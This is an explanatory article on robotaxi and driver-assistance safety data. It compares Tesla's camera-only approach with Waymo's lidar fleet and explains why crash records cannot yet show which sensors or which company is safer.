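Many of the crashes are minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes one Cybercab hitting a pothole and another being hit in a car park. Four of the eight Cybercabs were driverless and four had human supervisors. One crash happened at 53 mph, and Tesla listed its injuries as unknown.

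In five of Motorhead's 43 crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, and in at least four of those the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describe no crash during remote driving. Loynds adds that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that went well wouldn't appear in a crash report. The reports therefore show where the software needed help but provide little evidence of how often remote driving fails.

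### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has far more data on supervised driving, but the results are harder to interpret. In November 2025 it claimed that North American owners using FSD drove about 5 million miles per major collision, as O'Kane (2025) reported in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Motorhead says the company advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. In June 2026 Elluswamy made the more modest claim that FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on.

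The difference between nine and two probably comes largely from the choice of comparison. Tesla builds its national baseline from government estimates of mileage and crashes, which include old cars without automatic braking. Elluswamy compared Teslas with Teslas, which is fairer, although drivers still choose when to switch FSD on.

The mix of roads can also distort a single overall figure. In an invented example, FSD and human drivers both have 0.1 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.4 in cities. If FSD does 58% of its miles on highways and other drivers do 30%, FSD averages 0.23 crashes per million miles and the others average 0.31. FSD therefore appears 27% safer, although it is no safer on either kind of road. Motorhead takes the 58% from Tesla's October report, which put city driving at 42% of FSD miles.

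NHTSA's data include crash counts but not mileage. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) says Tesla reported 236 crashes with driver assistance engaged in July 2026, up from 135 in March. A growing number of users would raise the count even if the system were getting safer. Four of the July crashes were fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported other fatal crashes in November.

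In one of the July crashes, shortly after midnight in Maryland, a Tesla turned left across the path of an oncoming motorcycle, and three people died. Lidar might have helped if the cameras failed to pick out the motorcycle in the dark, but it might have made no difference if the network detected the motorcycle and misjudged what to do, or if the driver had intervened. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened because Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

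### Why the record can't isolate lidar

In August 2026, Waymo wrote that after more than 200 million miles "the data is clear" that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. But all those miles were driven with lidar and radar, so we can't tell from them how the same cars would have done with cameras alone. A month earlier, Elluswamy had cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human rate Waymo gives for Austin, average drivers would be expected to have 0.06 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so nearly any driver would have had none.

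Tesla's cars have driven millions of miles without lidar and with nobody at the wheel, so lidar is not strictly necessary for driverless operation. Musk was also wrong when he said in 2019 that anyone relying on lidar is doomed, since Waymo's cars use it and have driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

To find out which approach is safer, and by how much, we would have to separate the effect of the sensors from the companies' other differences. Waymo's cars drive on roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Its remote staff give advice, while Tesla's sometimes take the controls. Waymo began work in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Tesla removed its safety monitors only in January 2026.

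Tesla's early robotaxi record also covers a limited range of speeds and hours. In 2025 its robotaxis in Austin drove with an empty driver's seat only below 40 mph, and its Cybercab service there stopped at 11 p.m. before it moved to round-the-clock operation. The early record therefore leaves out many late-night hours, when crash rates are generally higher and lidar should help most because cameras have the least light. Neither company's record includes much driving in snow, since the cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any and Tesla's robotaxis work mostly in Texas and Florida.

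Suppose Tesla's injury rate, adjusted for location and reporting, were twice Waymo's. Missing lidar might multiply the rate by 1.6 and missing HD maps by 1.25, which together double it, while experience makes no difference. Or less experience might multiply the rate by 1.6 and missing maps by 1.25, while missing lidar makes no difference. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and more miles from the same two fleets wouldn't show which is right.

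### How many miles a fair comparison would need

Even to find out which *company* has fewer serious crashes would take a very long time. Suppose two fleets drive equally far, and one has r times the crash rate of the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to wait until the safer fleet had about

n = 3.9 / (√r − 1)²

crashes. If one rate is double the other, n is 23. If it is only 20% higher, n is about 430. Dividing by Waymo's crash rates gives the distance each fleet would have to drive.

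| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles per fleet if one rate is double | Miles per fleet if one rate is 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 2.1 billion | 39 billion |
| Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 79 million | 1.5 billion |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 34 million | 640 million |

At the weekly distances reported in October, Waymo would need about ten years to drive 2.1 billion miles, and Tesla would need about 70. Because the serious-crash rate is based on only three events, the required distance could be from 0.7 to 10 billion miles. Both companies would also replace their software many times during the test, so the result would be an average across systems that mostly no longer existed.

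Comparisons with human drivers need much less data. If Tesla drove about 18 million miles in Austin without a serious-injury crash, that would be fairly good evidence that it has fewer such crashes per mile than average drivers there. A twofold difference between the companies in airbag deployments could also become detectable within three years at Tesla's October pace, and sooner if its fleet keeps growing.
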